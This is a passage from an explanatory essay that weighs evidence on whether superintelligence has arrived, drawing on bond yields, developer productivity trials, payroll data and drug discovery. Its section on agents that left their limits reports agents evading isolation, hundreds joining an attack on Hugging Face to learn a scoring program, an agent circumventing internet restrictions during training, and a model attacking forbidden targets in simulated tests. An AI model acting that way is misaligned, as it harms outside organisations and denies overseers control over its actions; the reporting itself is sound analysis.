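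*r* = time preference + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth) + risk of death

Time preference is how much people prefer having things sooner, even when they will be no richer later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how strongly they dislike being poor in one year and rich in another. If time preference is 1%, the aversion is 1, yearly growth is 2% and the risk of death is ignored, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 20% a year, the rate would be 21%. A 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, or about 1% a year, would add about one percentage point.

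The equation overstates the interest rate when investors are unsure about future growth, as they would be in practice. Suppose they see a 20% chance that growth will be 20% a year for the next decade and an 80% chance that it will stay at 2%. Average growth is 5.6%, so the equation gives a rate of 6.6%. But a bond is worth more to its owner if growth stays low and the owner is poorer, so the low-growth case counts for more in the bond's price. The full calculation for a ten-year bond gives a rate of only 4.8%.

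The effect on interest rates has a limit. At worst, superintelligence makes a bond worthless to its owner, because everyone is either rich beyond need or dead. A 5% chance of that within ten years lowers the bond's value by 5%, which adds only about half a percentage point to the yearly rate. A 50% chance would add about seven points.

From 2023 to 2025 the real yield on ten-year US government bonds stayed between about 1% and 2.5%. That is lower than the 3% in the example for a world without superintelligence, so the equation isn't reliable enough to explain the level of rates exactly. Still, yields this low rule out a common belief among investors that superintelligence will probably transform or end the world within ten years, though investors could easily see a small chance of this without a noticeable effect on yields.

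Rising bond yields added to the unease about AI shares in the autumn of 2026, according to Khaleej Times. Possible causes of the rise include inflation and the technology companies' own borrowing. An increase of seven points in yields would have caused far more upheaval than a sell-off in technology shares.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in US bond yields, rather than their levels, around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth or catastrophe was closer. In a simple model of the kind behind the equation, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

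That result rests on only a few major releases, and plenty of other news moved bonds in the same weeks. Investors knew that new models were coming, so yields should respond only to how much better or worse a model was than expected. A good model that fell short of the rumours could lower yields. The study also stops before the agents of 2025 and 2026, which changed many people's minds about AI.

A deeper objection is that the equation treats everyone as one average person. If investors expect AI to make a few people very rich while many others lose their jobs, worried workers may save more, which pushes rates down even as the economy grows. It's also hard to profit from knowing better than other investors. Someone who bets on rising rates may lose money for years while waiting, and if the catastrophe comes, nobody will be able to collect the winnings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that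 a person who expects extinction doesn't need to collect anything, and can borrow now and enjoy the money.

### Markets or insiders

The writer Richard Hanania thinks people should trust such market signals more than what AI researchers say. He says those who regard AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or the end of the world listen to people in the industry. The case for markets is that investors lose money when they are wrong, and that prices combine the judgments of millions of people with different information. People who work at AI companies know the technology better, but many joined because they already believed in it, and they own shares whose value depends on others believing in it too.

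A critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel answered that the case for fast progress doesn't depend on trusting insiders, because anyone can look at the benchmarks. The critic argued that METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index and RE-Bench (a benchmark of AI research tasks) have all risen exponentially, and that extending those trends suggests very powerful AI is close. Hanania replied by citing Naam's comparison of such benchmarks with agents in real use.

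Markets have also missed large changes in AI before. Nvidia's share price fell by half in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and then rose more than tenfold in three years. An investor who had followed the benchmarks instead of the share price would have done very well. A low price can therefore reflect investors' failure to imagine a change, as well as good information. Investors aren't necessarily making the same mistake now, since they have paid close attention to AI for three years.

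Hanania's method works better for claims about AI already in wide use than for claims about unreleased models. Investors know a lot about what customers buy, and if superintelligence were already doing valuable work on a large scale, the revenue would be very hard to miss. They know much less about models that companies haven't released, where insiders have an advantage. Revenue also measures only what customers choose to pay, so evidence that they get more work done as a result has to come from their own accounts and from national statistics.

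## Productivity in firms and in national statistics

Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record every step between writing a line of code and releasing a finished program. If AI makes any kind of work more productive, the gain should appear in these records before it reaches company profits or economic growth.

### A trial that became hard to repeat

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster. The developers knew their projects very well and used tools that are now nearly two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

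METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the gain was probably larger than measured, because some developers refused to do half of their work without AI, at least for the $50 an hour on offer (the first trial paid $150). Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such job and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20, but if she keeps the long job out of the trial, the trial would measure no effect.

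*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's explanation, since the developers presumably held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for AI tools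 without limit.

The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate from this comparison is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

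Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came over the following months. Developers may have needed time to learn the tools, but better models also came out in those months. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after each new model. They found a jump just as large in August 2025, when no new model came out, so they could not tell how much any model had contributed.

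The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and many of the human reviews that remained were approvals without comment. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, though that measure misses many defects. The records also can't show whether customers got more out of the software.

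### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of the work. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

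| Stage | Output, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and pull requests rose 2.5-fold, but releases rose by only 30%. The doubling at He and colleagues' company may therefore have produced only a little more finished software.

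Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data can't show which, and they leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

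Developers might adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The team checked for this by looking at output before adoption and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and found no sign that such timing explained the results. They used the way the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is close to the values in Jones's models of the whole economy.

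### Wider use, but no more firms with profits to show

AI spread quickly among programmers. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI was writing 29% of the functions (small units of a program) that American developers produced in the language Python.

Other businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, but in late 2025 it began asking whether they used it in any business function. The new question covers more uses, so joining the two series would overstate growth. On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years. The question doesn't measure how much firms use AI, so one that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed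 over its customer service.

In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were extending their use of agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

The 37% figure relies on managers' own judgment, and it counts companies without measuring the size of the effect. If the same companies had gained 1% last year and 5% this year, the share would not have changed. Competition can also hide a real gain, because when every firm in an industry cuts its costs, customers may get the benefit through lower prices. Even so, wider use of agents did not raise the share of companies reporting any effect on profit, which counts against the claim that the technology already works like a staff of experts.

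### Growth and productivity in the United States

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government had first estimated 3.4% and raised the figure partly because companies had invested more in AI and software. Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%, according to *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Growth may not stay this strong, as *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reported an estimate of 2.9% for the following quarter.

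A data centre counts towards growth when a company builds it, whether or not anyone does useful work with it. The four largest operators spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. That increase equals about 1.2% of quarterly American output, which is roughly $8 trillion. The contribution to growth is smaller, because much of the money buys imported chips or pays for sites abroad. This part of growth measures how much companies are investing in AI rather than how productive AI is.

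Output per hour of work is the better measure. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported preliminary growth at an annual rate of 3.6% for the quarter, but only 2.1% over the whole year. Quarterly figures swing a lot, and the rate a year earlier was 5.2%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

AI can't explain all of that improvement, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT came out. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also raised its estimate from 2.0% to 2.2%, partly because people had worked fewer hours than it previously thought.

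A large effect from AI would be hard to miss in these figures. If AI had raised output per hour by 20% within a year in a tenth of the economy's work, it would have added about two percentage points to productivity growth. That is nearly all of the past year's growth, so everything else would have had to contribute almost nothing. An effect of a few tenths of a point could easily go undetected.

### Nordhaus's tests

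William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic check in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, and asked what the statistics should show as it approaches.

In his model, growth depends on how easily capital, such as computers, can replace labour. If the two are good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution above 1), the economy consists more and more of computers that produce other computers, and growth speeds up. In his example, computers improve by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for about 70 years and then rises sharply. Wages also rise quickly, but workers receive a shrinking share of total income.

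Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, and found they were not. His other six tests concern production. The table adds recent figures where they exist, though some measure slightly different things from his.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 | 0.25 between AI output and human effort in software, according to Demirer and colleagues |
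| Productivity grows faster and faster | No. It grew 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, after allowing for capital | Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 | Labour's share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio had slowly fallen | Equipment spending is growing fast, but this doesn't give the ratio |
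| Information technology and software make up more of all capital | Yes, but the takeoff is more than 100 years away | Spending on data centres should push this share up |
| Productivity accelerates outside the technology industry, which would reveal gains that the statistics miss inside it | No, up to 2014 | Output per hour in manufacturing rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026 |

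Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson wrote that Nordhaus's work set "a good standard for future efforts" and asked whether anyone had a simple model that fitted the data better.

The share of income that goes to capital has changed most clearly in the direction the theory predicts. If labour receives 53% of income, the remaining share is 47%. At Nordhaus's trend of 0.47 percentage points a year, that share would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his model, in about 70 years, almost the same date as he calculated. AI has probably contributed little so far. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that AI may have lowered labour's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points.

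The dates are the weakest part of Nordhaus's exercise because he extended slow trends in straight lines. Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth this year, too little to detect, and its contribution doubled every year. It would pass 20 points in less than eight years, but for the first few years his tests would still put the singularity about a century away. The tests are good at showing that explosive growth hasn't begun, but they may give little warning of it.

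Another problem with his test of how easily capital replaces labour is that it uses data about machines that couldn't do most mental work, so AI might change the result. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which capital and labour are poor substitutes at any given moment, but machines collect data and use it to take over more tasks. Growth can still become explosive in that model, so a low elasticity of substitution today doesn't rule it out.

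### Programmers' total pay

Hanson has proposed a test that should give an answer sooner. He argues that if AI made programmers much more productive, the total wages paid to them (their number multiplied by their average pay) should rise noticeably. He says this hasn't happened, but gives no figures.

The prediction depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI doubles what a programmer produces in an hour, pay per hour stays the same, and the price of software therefore halves. Programmers' total wages would then rise only if customers bought more than twice as much software. They would rise by 40% if customers bought 2.8 times as much, and fall by 30% if customers bought only 1.4 times as much.

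The gain in finished software also seems to be much smaller than a doubling. If programmers produce only 30% more of it per hour, their total pay rises by only 14%, even with the eager customers of the first case. That change would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the technology industry. Some of what customers spend also goes to AI companies instead of programmers. Flat total pay is therefore good evidence against a large increase in useful new software that people are eager to buy, but poor evidence about how well AI writes code.

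A reader of Hanson's blog also replied that it was too early to look. The reader said that many engineers had realised about a year earlier that agents would change their work, and that the quicker executives had started to respond perhaps six months after that. None of them had yet been through an annual pay review or drawn up a hiring plan with this in mind.

This explains flat salaries better than flat employment, because companies can hire and dismiss people in any month. Firms will have completed such a cycle by the middle of 2027. If programmers' total pay still hasn't moved by then, this explanation will no longer hold, and the remaining ones are weak demand for software or a small gain in finished work.

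### Why the gains might come late

The hiring cycle is a small example of the diffusion lag. Faster, Please! compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that drove all the machines through the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the order of the work. By the same reasoning, a bank that adds a chatbot to its old procedures shouldn't expect much until it redesigns them.

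Productivity can even fall at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 workers spend a year retraining and redesigning how the firm works, and output drops by 10% while hours stay the same. Measured productivity falls because the statistics largely leave out the value of the new skills and procedures. If output then rises to 20% above its original level, measured productivity jumps by a third from its low point, which is more than the true gain. A J-curve would therefore cause the statistics to understate AI's effect on productivity now and overstate it later.

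National productivity shows no such dip, but one would be hard to see if few firms are reorganising seriously or if other improvements offset it. A fairer test would look for the dip in the firms that have changed most. McKinsey's flat 37% is consistent both with a J-curve in those firms and with agents that aren't good enough to raise profits.

### Slow adoption or missing ability

Weak productivity results could reflect slow adoption, as a proponent might argue, or AI systems' lack of ability, as a critic might. Both explanations predict the same low average but different results for particular groups.

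If slow adoption is the problem, people who already use AI heavily should be producing far more finished work. Demirer and his co-authors studied only developers who had adopted the tools. Those developers' releases rose by 30%, though their colleagues and customers may have been slow to adapt.

Organisations without old habits should also do better. The company that He and colleagues studied gained 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones. Old ways of working may have limited the gains in older projects, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, which AI may handle better.

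The timing of the gains may better show whether the AI lacked ability or people lacked practice with it. If the AI lacked ability, output should jump when a better model arrives, even if the organisation hasn't changed. If people lacked practice, the gain should grow while the model stays the same. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed major model launches, and that the effect on commits grew from 40% with autocomplete to 180% with the newest agents, so better AI clearly made a difference at the coding stage. No study has yet cleanly separated the two explanations, but a large company could do so by keeping some teams on an old model for a year.

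People could also hand the slow stages to AI and see what goes wrong. The company with the doubling target did this with much of its code review, and the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. People may therefore have been doing some of the checking out of habit, in which case adoption was limiting productivity. Nobody has yet shown the same for deciding which product to build, where the work is ambiguous and models are weaker.

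Slow uptake by individuals can't be the main explanation in software, because the gains shrink even among people who use the tools every day. It explains much more in the rest of the economy, where most firms don't report using AI.

### Whether a worker-like AI would need decades

The comparison with electricity may not apply to superintelligence. Nordhaus pointed out that steam and electricity multiplied human work, while superintelligence would replace what is special about that work. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but if the aircraft needs no pilots, the number of people no longer limits output.

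The lag should shrink as AI becomes more capable. People had to work out how to rearrange factories for electric motors, but an AI that worked like a very good remote employee could plan the reorganisation itself. It could read the firm's documents, use its existing software and ask colleagues questions. Firms absorb new employees within months, and once a company had trained one such AI, it could run thousands of copies.

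Some delays would remain. A hospital has to satisfy regulators whoever wrote the application, and programmers are reluctant to accept rewritten code until somebody they trust has understood it. But these obstacles are much lower for a new company that uses AI from the start. The owner of a superintelligent system could also set up its own businesses to compete with slow customers instead of waiting for them.

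The diffusion lag is therefore a good defence of the claim that today's agents are more useful than the statistics suggest, but a much weaker defence of Musk's claim that superintelligence has already arrived. For his claim, the defence works only for a short time, or if the system's owner is holding the system back.

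## Effects on jobs, science, security and public debate

A large change in only a few places may not show up in national averages. A superintelligent system should first affect offices, laboratories and computer networks, where most of the work is thinking and much of it is already done on a screen. All three have changed, but nobody has yet reported anything there that only a superintelligence could explain.

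### Fewer beginners, as many experts

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

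The gap by the same measure was 15% in July 2025. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where they use it mainly as an aid.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample, so AI has not put people out of work on a large scale. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that language models are good at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while older workers also have what they learned on the job.

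Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived implies a different pattern. If a system were better than the best specialists, employers could also do without specialists, who cost more.

The study acknowledges that it doesn't establish that AI caused even the young workers' losses. The gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for how much education each occupation requires. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

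### Remote work as a rival cause

The jobs that AI might do are largely jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work, where 1 would mean that both measures rank occupations in the same order. Remote work gives employers a reason other than AI to avoid hiring beginners, who are harder to supervise and teach at a distance.

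Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. They then analysed the two together, which in effect relies on occupations where exposure to them differs, such as jobs that AI could do but that people can't do from home. The effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

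The timing of the fall in junior hiring also fits remote work as an explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the fall seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. Remote work also doesn't explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, or why the gap kept growing into 2026. Lambert and Schindler, whose data stop in 2025, don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. Remote work could have started the decline and AI could be prolonging it.

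Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment from June to August 2026 compared with the same months in earlier years. This is evidence against the idea that AI is now shutting graduates out of work altogether. Recent graduates' unemployment also hadn't risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Repeating the comparison with people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job showed no significant increase either. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was still higher than the rate for all workers in June, at 5.7% compared with 4.1%, according to KERA News.

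The 19% gap is compatible with the absence of a spike in unemployment, because a graduate who can't become a programmer may take another job. If 300 of every 1,000 young graduates would normally work in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall leaves 57 of them without those jobs. If 50 of the 57 find other work, unemployment among the 1,000 rises by only 0.7 percentage points, which is hard to detect in a survey. Those 50 may still earn less and learn less than they would have.

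Managers appear more willing to use AI instead of hiring beginners when the work is standardised. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. They randomly told managers either that the work was standardised or that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower for the complex work. A manager with access to a superintelligence would have little reason to treat the two kinds of work differently.

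The researchers had also predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise AI, but managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both experienced staff and beginners over the next two years, with a larger effect on beginners. These are intentions, which managers may change when they see what the tools can do.

### Hiring people back

Marcus treats rehiring as evidence that the singularity has not arrived. He calls it the Klarna effect, after the Swedish payments company that boasted of replacing staff with AI and later hired people again. Klarna's chief executive admitted that its reliance on a chatbot had gone too far, according to KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short, although it still credits AI with some of its quality gains.

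Such reversals look common in surveys. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half in which about 29% of companies had rehired for roles they had eliminated. Around 40% of managers surveyed said AI couldn't replace knowledge of how the organisation works, and 38% had underestimated how much human quality control it would need.

The percentage of companies that rehire can be high even if few workers return. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that 5.3% of laid-off workers at 142 companies later returned to the same employer. That rate had been steady for years until it recently began to rise. If each person has a 5.3% chance of returning, a company that dismisses seven people has a 32% chance of rehiring at least one. Robert Half counted roles, not people, so the figures aren't directly comparable,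 but a share of around 30% needn't mean that AI failed at 30% of companies.

Another survey, by SHL, a company that sells hiring tests, is harder to believe. According to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*, nearly one in five American workers surveyed said they had lost their job to AI and that their employer had then asked them back. Across the whole American workforce that would be about 30 million people, far too many to fit the payroll data. The headline gives the figure as a share of laid-off workers, which is more plausible.

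Some of the original cuts may have had little to do with AI. Employers gave AI as the main reason for almost 40% of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, but an analyst at Visier, the firm that supplied the 5.3% figure, called it a convenient explanation for layoffs. Companies also take time to reverse cuts. One that rehires in 2026 may be reacting to a chatbot it installed in 2024, so rehiring is better evidence of past overconfidence than of what the newest agents can do.

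### Who discovered the enzyme

Science should be one of the clearest places to see a superintelligence at work, because a discovery is new by definition and other scientists can check it. Mathematics has had a great proof, but a case from biology is more typical.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times put the resulting question in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

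Both accounts can be true. A model that receives four years of findings and supplies a missing step has helped with a discovery, but so has every member of the group that produced the findings. How much Claude contributed depends on what would have happened without it. It saved a few weeks if the group was that close to the answer, but contributed much more if the group had been stuck for years. Someone could test this by giving the same model only what was public before the group shared its work and seeing how far it gets.

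Such a test would matter well beyond this dispute, because scientists increasingly paste unpublished results into AI models, and a company that announces a discovery may not know which part came from the user. But the precise division of credit hardly matters to the claim that superintelligence has arrived, because a system far better than the best biologists should be producing discoveries in many fields where no group had already done four years of work.

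Medicine is a slower test, because a treatment has to go through trials in people no matter how capable its designer is. One AI-assisted treatment reached patients quickly because the drug already existed. In early 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to look for approved drugs that might help against Covid-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis medicine. In later trials it reduced deaths, and the American regulator approved it for hospital patients with Covid-19 in 2022.

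Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, which Xu and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could easily give a different result. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule, and the trial's first results came more than three years after that.

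*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% to 90% of these drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. Only about 40% had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that was about average. The numbers were small and the drugs came from older software, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules people can tolerate without getting better at predicting which ones would work.

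A superintelligence that began designing drugs in 2025 would probably have none on the market yet, so the lack of new cures is weak evidence against its existence. A sharp rise in the share of drugs that pass phase 2 trials would be an earlier sign than an approval.

### Agents that left their limits

Computer security has changed more visibly than medicine, because agents can act on a network within minutes. METR's investigation of August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the OpenAI test in July that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

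At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got around limits on its internet access and used an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

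Marcus blames the Hugging Face attack on missing safeguards. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, call it "a gross failure of security governance" rather than the emergence of superintelligence. They think people mistake such failures for an awakening because AI systems talk like us, which makes it easy to imagine a mind behind the text. A columnist for ITWeb objects to the phrase "gone rogue" because it makes it harder to hold responsible the people who gave the system its permissions and access.

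Others see the attack as the beginning of a loss of control. Mother Jones describes it as a prominent example of models prioritizing a good score over what their designers wanted. If that tendency persists, safeguards that contain today's agents may not contain more capable ones. Wang wrote in November that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraints.

These readings explain different things. Missing safeguards explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company when nobody had asked them to. Marcus, Riemer and Peter's reading would gain support if such incidents stopped once companies applied ordinary precautions. The September incident counts somewhat against it, because OpenAI had tightened its controls over the summer and an agent still got past a restriction, though OpenAI noticed and stopped the run.

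The results of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute are consistent with the September incident. The Next Web reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked forbidden targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that greater capability had not made the model better at staying within its limits, though the test doesn't show how often Astra would attack forbidden targets with its safeguards on.

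None of this requires superintelligence. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, which one would not expect from a system far better than the best human hackers. But the record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would look much the same if a more skilful system had escaped unseen.

Serious harm doesn't require superintelligence either. If each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of finding a way into a network, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. With a 0.1% chance each, at least one would still succeed about half the time. Many mediocre attackers can therefore succeed where one would probably fail, and agents are easy to copy. The ITWeb columnist argues more broadly that an unreliable system with too much access and too little supervision can cause major harm, even without ambitions of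 its own.

### Who benefits from the claim

Many critics think that talk of superintelligence is itself harmful. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made this case in a Noema essay quoted at length in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that when people believe superintelligence is inevitable, investors fund it, researchers join the companies building it, and governments hesitate to regulate those companies. He says the public also thinks less about matters such as the software that monitors warehouse workers.

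*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. El Louadi argues that attention to the speculative risks wastes public money, lets the largest firms pose as the only ones competent to keep AI safe, and leads people to accept present harms as necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

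He classes labour displacement as a documented risk, citing more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but that figure is a forecast, and payroll records show no widespread displacement so far. He also argued that AI research was yielding less and less because yearly gains on a well-known benchmark had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose, but gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. His statement that nobody had observed AI accelerating its own development needs revising, because METR found a year later that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although self-sustaining improvement remains unproven.

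The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believe in superintelligence, and that this belief makes them reckless. In his account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and released many copies into a poorly secured environment, because it wanted a good result on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" but not extinction.

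Newport's argument about recklessness doesn't depend on his other claim, that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope that lets people avoid technical details. METR's measurements at Anthropic provide such details, though they fall well short of proving that the process will continue. One of Newport's readers defended the tests, arguing that rivals, criminals and hostile governments will run agents without supervision anyway, so companies have to find out what happens. That is a reason to run such tests, but not to run them with weak containment.

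### Motive and truth

Warnings also come from people who gain nothing from the companies' success or who give something up. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. His departure is hard to explain as marketing.

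Some other voices are less clearly independent. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, are married to each other, and both gave grave warnings in November. According to Mother Jones, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One co-author of its Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. The warnings can still be sincere, but ten alarmed people from the same circle provide less evidence than ten who reached their views separately.

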